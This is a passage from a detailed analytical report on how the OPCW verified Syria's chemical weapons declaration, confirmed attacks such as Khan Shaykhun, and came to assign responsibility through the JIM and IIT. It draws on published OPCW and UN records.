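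Later evidence strengthened the inspectors' doubts. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian aircraft had dropped M4000 bombs filled with sarin on the town of Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017. That was more than two years after Syria should have had no chemical bombs left. The finding contradicts the claim that Syria had nothing left to declare, although it does not show that those bombs came from the missing 2,000.

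Most of the casings remain unaccounted for. Inspectors discovered undeclared munitions in May 2026. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that the OPCW had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that August. Even if all 42 belonged to the missing stock, they would make up only about 2 per cent of it. Syria may well have used or scrapped many of the others during the war, as it said.

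### Agents that Syria had not declared

The third issue began with Syria's list of chemical warfare agents. Syria at first declared four and added a fifth after consultations with the OPCW. Almost three years into the process, the OPCW reported that its sampling had detected four agents whose presence Syria had "not yet adequately explained".

Inspectors can find evidence of a nerve agent after the agent itself has gone. Many agents react with water, a process called hydrolysis, and break down into more stable chemicals that can remain on surfaces and in soil. A laboratory that identifies one of these chemicals can infer which agents might have produced it. The method is sensitive, but the result is sometimes ambiguous because a breakdown product may have more than one possible source.

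A sample could point to a Schedule 1 chemical without proving that one had been present. In late 2018 inspectors took samples at the Barzah research centre, and one contained ethyl ethylphosphonate, a Schedule 2 chemical. The laboratories reported that it "could be the primary hydrolysis product" of a Schedule 1 chemical, which allowed for an innocent explanation. The Syrian authorities promised to look into it, but two years later the OPCW was still waiting for a sufficient technical explanation.

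The result also shows that the clean March 2018 report on Barzah had settled little, because a negative sample can only rule out chemicals on the surface it came from, and a research centre has many surfaces.

Syria's own records also raised doubts about quantities, because they showed that it had produced more of some chemicals than it had declared. At one point Syrian officials said that they had used 15 tonnes of nerve agent and 70 tonnes of sulphur mustard in research. The inspectors found this hard to believe, since research needs only tiny amounts. Those 85 tonnes equal about 6.5 per cent of the 1,308 tonnes that Syria had declared. This discrepancy is a reason to take the outstanding issues seriously, because it came from Syria's own figures and not from a chemical trace that someone might have carried in on a tyre.

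No public report shows that the Secretariat has resolved the question of the agents. In June 2026 the new government declared another chemical used to make nerve agents, so the list it inherited was still incomplete twelve years after the DAT started work.

### Twenty-six issues, seven resolved

The Secretariat has raised 26 outstanding issues since 2014. Seven had been closed by May 2026 and 19 remained open, according to the OPCW's report for that month. *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (Mishra, 2025) gave the same figures for June 2025 but described the 26 as "originally flagged" by the OPCW, which is slightly misleading because 26 is a running total. The Secretariat must have added at least one issue between October 2020, when 19 were open after the 23rd round, and November 2022, when 20 were open.

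The number of unresolved issues did not fall after the discoveries of May 2026 or the amendments that followed. At the Security Council meeting of 3 September, Greece, Denmark and a group of three African states all still referred to 19 issues, according to the United Nations transcript, *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

These totals are a poor measure of how much might be missing. An issue about one laboratory counts the same as an issue about 2,000 bombs, and the monthly reports do not list or rank the issues. Seven closures out of 26 could mean that Syria had explained a quarter of the problem or a much smaller part of it. The Secretariat says that the remaining issues involve "large quantities" of potentially undeclared or unverified agents and munitions, which suggests the smaller part.

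The amendments are a better measure of what the DAT achieved under Assad. Mishra counts 20, and according to al-bab, Syria made many of them in light of what inspectors had discovered. The team could get Syria to admit things, but often only after finding evidence of them. The government could leave out anything inspectors had not yet found, without consequences.

The new government's amendments of June 2026 added the production facility, the nerve agent ingredient, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026). Inspectors had again made the discovery first, but this time the Syrian authorities helped them and declared the results within weeks.

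### How Syria slowed the work

The Secretariat caused six months of the delay by calling off the round planned for March 2020. But the Syrian government could also hold up the team without openly refusing to cooperate. It could answer a question with a new story that needed checking, as it did over al-Sayed, promise to look into a laboratory result and then send nothing useful, or withhold documents. The DAT had been asking for some declarations and records since 2019, and the Secretariat eventually sent Syria a list of everything still missing. In November 2022, Global Issues' *'Gaps, inconsistencies and discrepancies' continue over Syria's chemical weapons stance* (2022) reported that Syria had still not provided the declarations and records.

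Syria's most effective obstruction was to refuse a visa to the DAT's lead expert in 2021. The Secretariat would not send the team without that person, so the 25th round of consultations did not go ahead. In November 2022, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, told the Security Council that all the Secretariat's efforts to organise the round had failed.

Resolution 2118 had obliged Syria to accept the personnel whom the OPCW designated, so its refusal to accept the lead expert was hard to defend in law. The refusal also kept out the person most likely to notice changes in Syria's story, because the lead expert had heard each version over several years. Syria benefited from the delay whether or not the Secretariat gave way. Giving way would in effect have let Syria veto its inspectors. The Secretariat stood firm and protected the principle that Syria could not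 choose who inspected it, but it lost its meetings in Damascus, and with them the chance to question people and take samples.

The Secretariat reported the refusal to the Executive Council and the Security Council month after month, but it could not make Syria issue the visa. In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to resolve every issue, and Syria ignored the deadline. Mishra reports that when inspectors returned in March and April 2025, the interim authorities issued the visas, provided security escorts and gave full access to sites and staff.

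### Were the remaining issues only technical?

Assad's government maintained that it had met its obligations and that the remaining questions were technical matters it had answered. Russia supported it, and has kept to much of this position since Assad fell. At the September 2026 meeting, the Russian representative said that the Secretariat could have settled the issues much earlier if it had acted in good faith, but that it had prolonged the process for more than ten years to put pressure on Damascus. He also questioned whether the newly found weapons had belonged to the former government, because armed groups had held much of the country during the war and the Islamic State group had used chemical weapons of its own.

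The Secretariat has called the substance of the open issues a "serious concern" because of the quantities that might be involved. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025), the Director-General blamed the delay on "11 years of obstruction by the former regime".

The record mostly supports the Secretariat. In 2020, the Secretariat closed three issues after Syria had sent new information on eight, which would be unlikely if it planned to keep the case open whatever Syria sent. The theory about armed groups might explain a shell in a ditch, but it does not explain why the government's own records showed more production than its declaration, or why officials gave three accounts of the samples from al-Sayed. Syria also amended its declaration twenty times, repeatedly admitting that earlier versions had been wrong.

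Russia's demand for verifiable evidence has more force for people outside the OPCW, because the DAT's detailed reports are confidential and the monthly reports reduce years of sampling to a few sentences. Much of what the public knows about Hafir 1 and al-Sayed comes from a leak to one journalist. The Secretariat had reasons for secrecy, since the papers describe how to make nerve agents and where a state stored them, but outsiders had to take much of its case on trust.

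A single sample can show that a declaration is false, but sampling can't show that it is complete. A government that had lost its records, or whose experts had died or fled, might be unable to close an issue even if it had nothing to hide. Syria's new authorities are in a similar position. They told the Secretariat in 2025 that they lacked the knowledge to identify what their predecessors had left undeclared. Some of the 19 issues may never be closed for that reason, so an open issue is weaker evidence of hidden weapons than it might seem. The evidence against Assad's government was strong because that government had records and staff to draw on and still gave answers that did not hold up.

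### What the team could do without Syria's cooperation

Whatever the 2013 decision said about access, the DAT depended on the government it was checking for visas, escorts, documents and witnesses. It still showed that the declaration was wrong on several points, got Syria to correct some of them, and recorded the rest in enough detail that the OPCW never certified the declaration. Without the DAT, the destruction of the last declared chemicals in January 2016 might have been mistaken for the end of the Syrian programme.

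The team could not force Syria to tell the truth about what remained, and it could not easily look beyond the places it already knew about. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the Secretariat now has information that more than 100 others may have been involved. Comparing a declaration with samples and records from declared sites is a good way to find errors in it, but is unlikely to reveal a storehouse that the declaration omits.

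The events of 2026 come close to a test of how much the government's attitude mattered. That May, inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions while working under the same mandate to verify Syria's initial declaration and the same legal framework from 2013. The comparison is imperfect because by then the Secretariat also had a new office for the work, extra money and boxes of documents from the former government's archives. But the new authorities had handed over those documents, and they helped the inspectors reach the sites.

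## How did the OPCW establish whether chemical weapons had been used?

In April 2014, while ships were still carrying Syria's declared chemicals out of the country, allegations emerged of chlorine attacks on civilians (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/2215*, 2015). Checking Syria's declaration could not settle whether the allegations were true, because in practice Syria did not have to declare chlorine. On 29 April the Director-General announced the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM), which would establish whether toxic chemicals had been used as weapons, but not who had used them. OPCW (2014) reported that every delegation that spoke at the Executive Council supported the mission and that Syria had agreed to accept it.

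### The mission's legal basis

The Director-General based the mission on his general authority to uphold the treaty's object and purpose, and on Syria's consent. The two sides agreed on the terms in letters of 1 and 10 May 2014, which OPCW (2015) published ten months later.

The terms named five places to visit, including the villages of Kafr Zita, Talmenes and Al-Taman'ah, and let the team ask for others. After consulting the government, the team could enter any area that the chemical might have affected, as well as hospitals and refugee camps. Syria had to preserve the sites as far as possible, help find witnesses and let samples leave without customs checks. In return, it had a say in the dates, received the team members' names and was entitled to a share of every environmental sample.

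Syria could promise safe access only to areas it controlled. On 27 May 2014, a roadside bomb hit the OPCW team's convoy on the way to Kafr Zita, and gunmen fired on it and briefly detained some of the team's members. They all returned safely. The team then did much of its work in neighbouring countries, where it could meet survivors and doctors. It concluded with "a high degree of confidence" that someone had used chlorine in Kafr Zita, Talmenes and Al-Taman'ah between April and August 2014.

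On 4 February 2015, the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a decision expressing serious concern at that finding. According to the OPCW's record, 40 of the Council's 41 members voted in favour. The UN Security Council recalled the decision in resolution 2209 the following month, and the OPCW's Council adopted another decision in November 2015 after three more FFM reports. These texts required the team to study all available information about chemical attacks in Syria, whether from the government or others. They gave the team a basis for investigating sarin and mustard agent, which the 2014 terms did not mention.

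The table compares the FFM with an investigation of alleged use under Part XI of the Verification Annex.

| | Part XI investigation | Fact-Finding Mission |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A request from a member state | The Secretariat's judgement that an allegation is credible |
| When the team leaves | As soon as it is safe; the Director-General must explain a delay beyond 24 hours | "At the earliest opportunity", with dates for site visits agreed with Syria |
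| Deadline for the final report | 30 days after the team returns | None |
| Access | Affected areas, hospitals, refugee camps and other relevant places | The same places, but Syria guaranteed entry only where it was in control |

According to the International Peace Institute (2017), a research organisation in New York, the FFM also had no mandate to assign responsibility, whereas an investigation requested under Article IX would examine whether a member state had used a chemical weapon.

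Syria also brought allegations to the FFM. In December 2014 it reported several incidents involving chlorine, and the Director-General replied that a team would need to visit Damascus to investigate them. By 10 March 2015, Syria had not confirmed a date for the visit.

### From an allegation to a finding

Although the FFM's legal basis was improvised, the team followed the OPCW's existing procedures for investigations of alleged use, with small changes to the standard questionnaires. The FFM's report on Khan Shaykhun, a town in north-western Syria, describes these methods (OPCW, 2017).

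An investigation began when the Secretariat learned of an allegation from the media or a government. Staff checked whether the available information made the allegation credible. The team then decided whether to visit the site. The team considered what evidence a visit could produce, how dangerous the journey would be, whether casualties and witnesses had crossed a border and would talk, and whether visas and permits could arrive in time.

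The team usually found witnesses through non-governmental organisations or governments. Interviewers let each person describe what had happened without prompting, then asked follow-up questions. They recorded the conversation and replaced the person's name with a number, since many witnesses feared their details would leak. The team also checked whether the medical evidence fitted a chemical attack. The suspected chemical had to be a biologically plausible cause of the symptoms, the symptoms had to appear at the right time, and there could be no other likely explanation.

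Where possible, inspectors took samples themselves or watched medical staff take them. When they had to accept samples from others, they asked for photographs, video and testimony showing where each had come from. The FFM could guarantee the chain of custody (the record of who held a sample from collection to analysis) only from the moment it received the sample. From then on, a team member kept the sample with them or under a tamper-proof seal, and both sides signed for every transfer.

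The samples went to the OPCW's laboratory in Rijswijk, the Netherlands, where staff split most of them and sent the parts to two designated laboratories. The OPCW says these laboratories work independently of each other. If both get the same result, an error by one of them is unlikely to explain it. But matching results do not rule out that someone contaminated the sample before the team received it.

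The FFM therefore ranked evidence by how closely the team had controlled it. Primary evidence consisted of first-hand testimony and of samples taken in the team's presence. Samples, photographs and videos supplied by witnesses were secondary evidence if testimony or documents supported them. Uncorroborated testimony, press reports and information from governments ranked lowest.

In later reports, the FFM asked whether all this evidence gave "reasonable grounds" to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. Reasonable grounds means, roughly, enough reliable and consistent information for a sensible person to believe it happened. This standard is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. The OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) describes it as the usual standard for international fact-finding bodies. The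 Khan Shaykhun report expressed "utmost confidence" in some findings and less in others, without using the phrase "reasonable grounds".

### Khan Shaykhun, April 2017

Early on 4 April 2017, people in Khan Shaykhun, a town held by opposition forces, began to collapse with muscle spasms and breathing difficulties. Most had no visible injuries. The FFM learned of the incident from the media that morning and had a team ready by noon. Two inspectors left the next day for Turkey, where ambulances had taken some of the casualties. On the way they heard that pathologists were about to examine three of the dead, and they arrived at the autopsies that night.

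On 8 April, six inspectors visited three hospitals. One had discharged all its attack victims the day before, and most of the victims in the other two were too ill to talk. The inspectors interviewed one patient and one doctor, and watched staff take blood from ten patients and urine from five. By 22 June, the FFM had interviewed 34 people and collected 415 photographs, 178 videos and 699 pages of records.

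The team never reached Khan Shaykhun, so it could not look for munition fragments, choose where to take soil samples, find its own witnesses in the street, or visit the Syrian clinics that had treated the first casualties. Other people supplied every sample from the site, between one week and two months after the attack.

| Samples | Who collected them | What laboratories found |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue and blood from three people who died | Turkish pathologists, with the FFM present | Signs of sarin or a similar substance in all three |
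| Blood from ten hospital patients | Turkish medical staff, with the FFM present | Seven positive |
| Blood and other specimens from seven casualties | Idlib Health Directorate, in opposition territory | Seven positive |
| Blood and other specimens from seven casualties | Syrian American Medical Society, a medical charity | Four positive, three inconclusive |
| Soil, rock, vegetation and dead animals | Syrian Civil Defence, the rescue service known as the White Helmets | Sarin in soil from the crater |
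| Soil and metal from the crater | An unnamed volunteer, who gave them to the Syrian government | Sarin |

The FFM used DNA to check the origin of some of the samples it had not seen anyone collect. The Health Directorate's list included a witness the FFM had interviewed, so the FFM took fresh blood from him. His DNA matched the Directorate's sample, and both samples were positive. DNA also matched a sample from the Syrian American Medical Society to one of the ten hospital patients. These checks covered only two of the fourteen casualties, but they make it harder to believe that either organisation had invented its patients. Partly through these checks, the FFM confirmed that 17 casualties had been exposed, in addition to the three people who had died in Turkey.

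The phrase "sarin or a sarin-like substance" is cautious because the medical tests look for what remains of sarin after it binds to proteins in the body, and a close chemical relative can leave the same traces. The soil from the crater helped narrow down the substance, because both designated laboratories found sarin itself in it, along with by-products of sarin production and the first chemical that sarin breaks down into.

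Syrian government scientists at the Barzah research centre also found sarin in soil from the crater and gave the FFM their results. The OPCW's laboratory then tested the government's samples and found sarin in the same soil and in two metal objects from the crater. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, argued that the agreement between results from opposing sides helped to dispel doubts about the chain of custody. The agreement is strong evidence that nobody added sarin to the samples after they left the town, but it does not rule out tampering at the crater, because both sets came from a place that the government's opponents controlled.

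The blood and tissue samples are stronger evidence than samples from the crater, because pouring sarin into the crater after the event would not put it in the organs of three people whose autopsies the FFM attended. The team estimated from records and testimony that about 100 people had died and at least 200 others had survived acute exposure.

The evidence for where the sarin came from was good but less direct. It consisted of the soil results, witness accounts and the position of the casualties. The casualties lay downhill from the crater, where a gas heavier than air would have flowed. The FFM called the crater the likely point of release.

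The OPCW then had to decide whether someone had used the sarin as a weapon or released it by accident. Residents said they heard a jet swoop but no loud explosion. Two witnesses presented by the government disagreed. One said that an armed group had stored munitions and barrels in a house. The other said that an explosion had woken him at about seven and that he had seen a cloud over a "chemical warehouse". Both said that no aircraft had appeared until about eleven.

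The FFM published this account but said it could not corroborate it because it had been unable to interview more such witnesses. It concluded that the number of victims, the terrain, the chemical and the likely point of release all indicated a deliberate attack. The FFM did not test the warehouse theory point by point, though some of the government's own results count against it. Tests at Barzah found sarin in soil from the crater but no relevant chemicals in soil from several houses, although it is unclear whether one of those houses was the alleged warehouse.

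The FFM could not establish how the sarin had arrived, because it had no munition parts. It issued its report on 29 June 2017, twelve weeks after the attack. The Joint Investigative Mechanism later blamed the Syrian government.

### Russia's objections

Russia did not dispute that someone had used sarin or a similar substance. Its ambassador to the OPCW acknowledged the use to the Executive Council on 5 July and cited the Syrian government's samples as part of the proof (Shulgin, 2017, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*). He instead criticised how the team had worked and what it had left unanswered. The FFM's side of the argument has to come from its report, published six days before he spoke.

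His main complaint was that nobody had visited the site. The FFM agreed that immediate access gives the best evidence, but it had no permission to enter when it first deployed, and a journey through the fighting was too dangerous. The Director-General later ruled out a visit because the use of sarin was not in dispute and the risk "far outweighed" any extra corroboration. That was a reasonable decision after the 2014 convoy attack, but it left open how the sarin had been delivered, the question on which the two sides' accounts differed most.

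On 14 July, Shulgin argued that the FFM should have answered that question. Under the 2014 terms, it was to "gather facts regarding the allegations", which he took to include the type of container and the means of delivery. The wording supports him, and although the Council's decisions kept the FFM from assigning responsibility, they did not forbid it to establish how a weapon worked. The team also included munitions experts. People in the town had told the FFM that they had secured remnants from the crater and might hand them over later. By the time of the report, the FFM had not received them, and someone had filled the crater with cement. Shulgin called the explanation that the road needed repair "laughable".

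He also wanted inspectors to visit Shayrat, the government air base that the United States had bombed after the attack. Syria had guaranteed their safety there, so danger was no reason to stay away. But a visit would mainly have helped establish who was responsible, which was outside the FFM's mandate.

The objection about custody was partly right. On 9 November, Shulgin quoted an OPCW rule against accepting a sample for verification if its integrity was questionable, for example because it had been outside OPCW custody. The FFM had listed the document containing this rule among those it followed. It acknowledged that it could not verify the full history of samples from the site, and classed them as secondary evidence. But Shulgin overstated the objection in July when he said that none of the team's material was primary evidence. The FFM had watched medical staff take specimens from the three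 bodies and ten patients, and had kept custody of the specimens until they reached the OPCW's laboratory. Those specimens would be enough to establish exposure even without the soil samples.

Russia did not apply the rule consistently either. The government samples that Shulgin cited came from an unnamed volunteer. He also complained that the FFM had not reported on material that Russian soldiers had collected after alleged attacks in Aleppo and the village of Um-Housh. That material had also been outside OPCW custody, so a ban on all such samples would have excluded Russia's evidence as well as the opposition's.

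Two of his other criticisms are more persuasive. The FFM did not analyse the metadata of the photographs and videos it received, which might have helped show when and where they were made. Unlike a visit to the town, this would have put nobody in danger. The team also relied on organisations working in opposition areas to find most of its witnesses. It could compare the accounts of the 34 people it interviewed, but people chosen through similar networks may share assumptions or loyalties. This is a greater concern for reports of hearing a jet than for blood tests, where it matters little.

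Shulgin also objected that nearly all the staff came from countries hostile to the Syrian government, and he proposed adding Russians and Iranians. Syria had obtained a promise of a "balanced composition" in 2014. A more varied team might have made the choice of witnesses easier to defend, though it would not have changed the chemical findings.

He was also suspicious of the secrecy around another inquiry, into an attack on the town of Ltamenah on 30 March 2017. The FFM had worked on it for six months without telling the Council, he said, and news of sarin on bomb fragments emerged a day before the Security Council discussed renewing the Joint Investigative Mechanism. The timing does not show that anyone manipulated the result. The team had good reason to conceal its witnesses' identities, but it could have done so without keeping the inquiry secret.

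### The overall record

By June 2024, the FFM had issued 22 reports on 74 alleged attacks. It had concluded that chemical weapons were used or probably used in 20 of the alleged attacks (OPCW, 2024). The chemical was chlorine in 14 of these cases, sarin in three and mustard agent in three. The other 54 cases, or 73 per cent, remained unconfirmed.

An attack may have taken place even if the FFM could not confirm it. The June 2024 report covered two incidents from 2017 that the Syrian government had reported. The government said that the Islamic State group had fired munitions containing an unknown gas at soldiers near Qalib al-Thawr in August, and that mortars with "poisonous" gas had struck soldiers at al-Balil in November. The FFM interviewed witnesses, visited relevant places and studied medical records, but found contradictions and gaps. It could not assess what the soldiers had been exposed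 to and decided that it lacked reasonable grounds to confirm either attack.

The high proportion of unconfirmed cases suggests that the FFM did not simply accept what it was told. It also shows how much the war prevented the FFM from establishing. Even if all 74 cases were among the 336 attacks that, according to Greengarden, researchers had documented, the FFM had examined fewer than a quarter of those attacks.

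Having no deadline let the team wait for witnesses and laboratory results, which a 30-day limit might have prevented. But the report on Qalib al-Thawr and al-Balil came more than six years after the incidents, by which time memories had faded and new physical evidence was unlikely to be found.

### Work inside Syria since November 2025

After Assad's fall, the Office of Special Missions took over the FFM's mandate, and its teams resumed fact-finding inside Syria in November 2025. They interviewed witnesses and, in December, visited the site of an alleged attack in the Aleppo area, where they collected samples and other possible evidence. In January 2026, the new authorities told the OPCW they were willing to help it reach witnesses and physical evidence.

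In March 2026, the OPCW was still preparing a report on five allegations covering 16 reported incidents. It had asked Syria for information about a device linked to an alleged attack at Tallet al-Kbayneh on 19 May 2019, and for military logs, daily reports and flight records. For attacks this old, such records may be more useful than soil samples, because they could show which aircraft were flying, and investigators could compare them with what witnesses remember.

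## How did investigators come to name those responsible?

The Fact-Finding Mission depended on Syria's consent, and Syria would probably have refused a team with the power to name attackers. Leaving that power out of the mandate also fitted the OPCW's division of labour, in which the Secretariat establishes facts and the member states decide whether a government has broken the Convention. The members could not agree about Syria, so the mission went on confirming attacks without anyone deciding who had carried them out.

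### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

On 7 August 2015, the UN Security Council tried to close this gap by unanimously adopting resolution 2235, which created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM). The JIM was to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the people, groups or governments that had carried out, organised or sponsored the attacks. Russia voted for the resolution, so it did not object in principle to an international body naming perpetrators, at least when the Security Council, where it had a veto, controlled the mandate.

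The JIM started work that September under a three-member panel and relied heavily on the FFM's evidence. It first chose nine attacks from 2014 and 2015 to investigate, listed in its fourth report (United Nations, 2016). It named a culprit in four and did not name one in the other five: two in Kafr Zita (which the OPCW now spells Kafr Zeita), two in Al-Taman'ah and one in Binnish. In October 2017 it assigned responsibility for two later attacks. The table follows Hart's summary of all six findings.

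| Attack | Chemical | Held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Talmenes, 21 April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Qmenas, 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Sarmin, 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Marea, 21 August 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State |
| Um-Housh, 16 September 2016 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State |
| Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | Sarin or a similar substance | Syrian government |

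Bertha describes the JIM as extremely conservative in assigning blame, and the five cases it left open support this. Its findings against Islamic State also make it hard to argue that it existed only to accuse the Syrian government.

The Khan Shaykhun case mattered most politically. According to the OPCW (2020), the JIM reviewed the logs of the Shayrat air base and found that Su-22s had been flying from it in early April 2017. Only Syria flew the Su-22, a Soviet-designed ground-attack jet, in that part of the war. Samples from the town, including some supplied by the Syrian government, contained hexamine, a chemical Syria had used to make sarin in the programme it declared in 2013. Hexamine also has civilian uses, so it would be weak evidence by itself.

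Russia objected that the JIM had investigated the attack from its offices in The Hague and New York. Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian foreign ministry official, said that its staff should have gone to the town and to Shayrat, and that local commanders had guaranteed safe access to the town. The JIM's case, like the FFM's, was weaker because nobody had examined the crater. Syria was partly to blame for the trouble over Shayrat. In July Edmond Mulet, the head of the JIM, had said that he was open to visiting both places, but that Syria had not supplied the flight logs, the record of movements at the base or the names of the people his staff would interview.

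### How the vetoes ended it

Russia began protecting Syria from the consequences of these inquiries before the JIM reached its conclusion. On 12 April 2017 it vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have condemned the attack on Khan Shaykhun and called on Syria to follow the investigators' recommendations. Ten of the Council's fifteen members had voted in favour.

The JIM's mandate was due to expire that November. Russia wanted to read the report on Khan Shaykhun before deciding whether to renew it, while the United States wanted the renewal first. Russia could use a pending renewal to put pressure on the investigators, and an early renewal would have removed that pressure. On 24 October, two days before the JIM issued its report, Russia vetoed a one-year extension. It vetoed an American draft on 16 November and a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension the next day. Russia's own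 draft, which Bolivia put to the vote, won support only from Bolivia, China, Kazakhstan and Russia, according to Notte, a specialist on Russian policy in the Middle East.

The FFM could still confirm new attacks, but no international body with a mandate for chemical weapons could say who had carried them out. A single permanent member of the Security Council had been able to shut down the JIM because the Council had to renew the JIM's mandate.

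### The decision of June 2018

Britain took the question to the Conference of the States Parties, where no state has a veto. Britain had its own reason to act after the nerve agent attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury in March 2018. At a special session on 27 June 2018, the Conference adopted the British proposal by 82 votes to 24 as decision C-SS-4/DEC.3, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*.

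The proposal needed 71 votes, two-thirds of those cast, and passed comfortably with 82. But the 82 states in favor were fewer than half of the OPCW's members, because many abstained or stayed away. Bertha writes that some of the neutral states saw no way to reconcile the other two camps.

Paragraph 10 required the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria "by identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. This wording echoes the duty in Part XI to report anything that might show a weapon's origin, so the drafters could present the new task as an extension of an old one. The decision also allowed the Director-General to help any member identify the perpetrators of an attack on its territory, if that member asked. The Secretariat created the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) to carry out paragraph 10.

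### Could the OPCW lawfully assign blame?

Russia called the decision illegitimate, arguing that the Convention gives the OPCW no power to assign blame for an attack and that only the Security Council may do so. In Russia's view, the Conference had changed the treaty by an ordinary vote when it should have used the amendment procedure, which a single negative vote can block.

The convention's text gives the argument some support. No article mentions a team to identify perpetrators, and Part XI does not require investigators to name who used a weapon. When governments wanted the perpetrators identified in 2015, they went to the Security Council.

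Supporters of the decision relied on Article VIII. Paragraph 19 lets the Conference make decisions on "any questions, matters or issues related to this Convention". Paragraph 20 makes it responsible for reviewing compliance, and paragraph 37 requires the Secretariat to carry out the functions the Conference delegates to it. The Conference could hardly review compliance with a ban on using chemical weapons if nobody was allowed to find out who had used them. The negotiators also clearly expected the OPCW's members to judge one another, since Article VIII directs the Executive Council to consider "cases of non-compliance" and a challenge inspection ends with the Council deciding whether the inspected state broke the treaty.

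Russia's claim about the Security Council is the weaker part of its case. The UN Charter gives the Council primary, not sole, responsibility for peace and security, and naming an attacker is not a sanction. Other bodies had already named attackers in Syria. In early 2017, a commission of inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported that Syrian aircraft had dropped chlorine bombs on eastern Aleppo throughout 2016. The 2018 decision did not exclude the Security Council either. The Secretariat must send the IIT's reports to the UN Secretary-General, who forwarded the first one to the Council within a week, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 April 2020 from the Secretary-General* (2020) records.

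Article VIII lets the Conference give the Secretariat a task, but an ordinary vote cannot impose new duties on members. Syria's duty to cooperate with the IIT therefore had to come from Article VII of the Convention and Security Council resolution 2118. The Secretariat also cannot convict a state or a person. The IIT accepted this and described itself as a fact-finding body with no authority to make "final findings of non-compliance".

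That distinction is smaller than it looks. The IIT concluded in its first report that there were reasonable grounds to believe that "the Syrian Arab Republic used chemical weapons". Any use of chemical weapons by a member breaches Article I, so the Executive Council mainly had to decide whether it believed the finding and what to do about it. Russia was right that the decision gave the Secretariat real influence over a political judgement. But any inquiry into compliance gives investigators that kind of influence, and the Conference had the power to order one.

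Russia repeated the objection after the IIT began work. In October 2019 its ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, complained to the Executive Council that the team was operating "almost autonomously" and outside the Council's control. Notte found that disputes over the OPCW teams working on Syria had by then become inseparable from the wider confrontation between Russia and the West.

### How the IIT worked

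The IIT began work in June 2019. It counted 39 incidents in which the FFM had confirmed the use or likely use of chemical weapons. The FFM's own later total was lower, at 20 cases, probably because it counted repeated attacks on one place as a single case. The IIT set aside the six incidents for which the JIM had named a culprit, which left 33.

The 2018 decision refers to cases on which the JIM "has not issued a report". The IIT took this to mean cases in which the JIM had not reached a conclusion about responsibility. This reading allowed the IIT to consider the attack on Kafr Zeita of 18 April 2014, which the JIM had investigated and reported on without naming anyone. The IIT put it on a shortlist of nine incidents, chosen mainly by the number of casualties, the quality of the existing evidence and the chemical involved.

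Syria refused to recognise the IIT, so the team could not visit the scene of an attack or question anyone in government territory. It could not compel anyone to testify or hand over records. For its first report it interviewed 20 people, received help from 16 member states, used the JIM's archives and commissioned work from laboratories, forensic institutes and munitions specialists. Campaign groups and rescue workers also put it in touch with witnesses. The IIT did not pay these intermediaries, who had to ensure that nobody had pressured the witnesses. The IIT decided not to treat Syria's refusal to cooperate as evidence of guilt.

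### Three attacks on Ltamenah

In March 2017 armed groups launched an offensive towards the city of Hama and came within five kilometres of it. They used Ltamenah, 24 kilometres north-west of the city, as a supply hub. The IIT chose three attacks on Ltamenah for its first report because they were serious and close together in time and place. It found reasonable grounds to believe the following.

| Date and time | Weapon | Aircraft and base | People affected |
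|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March, about 6:00 | M4000 bomb containing sarin | Syrian Su-22, Shayrat | At least 16 |
| 25 March, about 15:00 | Cylinder containing chlorine | Syrian helicopter, Hama | At least 30 |
| 30 March, about 6:00 | M4000 bomb containing sarin | Syrian Su-22, Shayrat | At least 60 |

#### Matching the sarin

Syria made its sarin by a binary process, in which crews mixed the final ingredients shortly before use. The key ingredient was methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF), and the others were isopropanol and hexamine. The raw materials and method used to make DF affect which other chemicals end up in the sarin, and those chemicals together form a kind of signature.

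The OPCW had DF from the stockpile that Syria gave up, so the IIT could test for a match. Three designated laboratories analysed five samples of this DF. One laboratory then made sarin from two of those samples and, for comparison, from its own DF. The chemicals found in these experiments correlated strongly with those found in Ltamenah on both days and with those from Khan Shaykhun. The IIT knew of no other government or group that had made sarin in this way.

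The details are in a classified annex, so outside chemists cannot check how distinctive the signature is. But every member state can read the annex, including Russia and Iran, which both questioned the report's reliability. The comparison is strong evidence of who made the sarin, but it cannot show who dropped it, so the IIT also needed evidence about the bombs and the aircraft.

#### The bombs

Only Syria designed and built the M4000 bomb. It weighs 350 kilograms and has two compartments separated by a membrane. The front holds DF, and the back holds isopropanol and hexamine. Before the bomb is loaded, a paddle pierces the membrane and mixes them. On impact, a small charge of about three kilograms of TNT opens the casing, leaving larger and blunter fragments than a conventional bomb does.

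The remains from 30 March were the best evidence. They included two filling plugs, part of a mixing paddle and a tail fin, and specialists thought it "more than likely" that they came from an M4000. The plugs were intact, and technicians had considerable difficulty opening them. Inside they found chemicals consistent with Syrian sarin, which someone could hardly have added afterwards. The paddle assembly still contained the kind of grease needed to lubricate it.

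The evidence from 24 March was thinner. Eleven months after the attack, the FFM received six pieces of metal from the crater. The IIT relied on only one, part of a nose cone, after tracing its history through videos and interviews. It set aside a larger piece because it could not confirm where the metal had been or which bomb it came from. A second nose fragment had reached the FFM among items from the later attack, and the experts found only a "realistic possibility" that it came from an M4000. The IIT's use of the remaining evidence is more credible because it discarded material it doubted.

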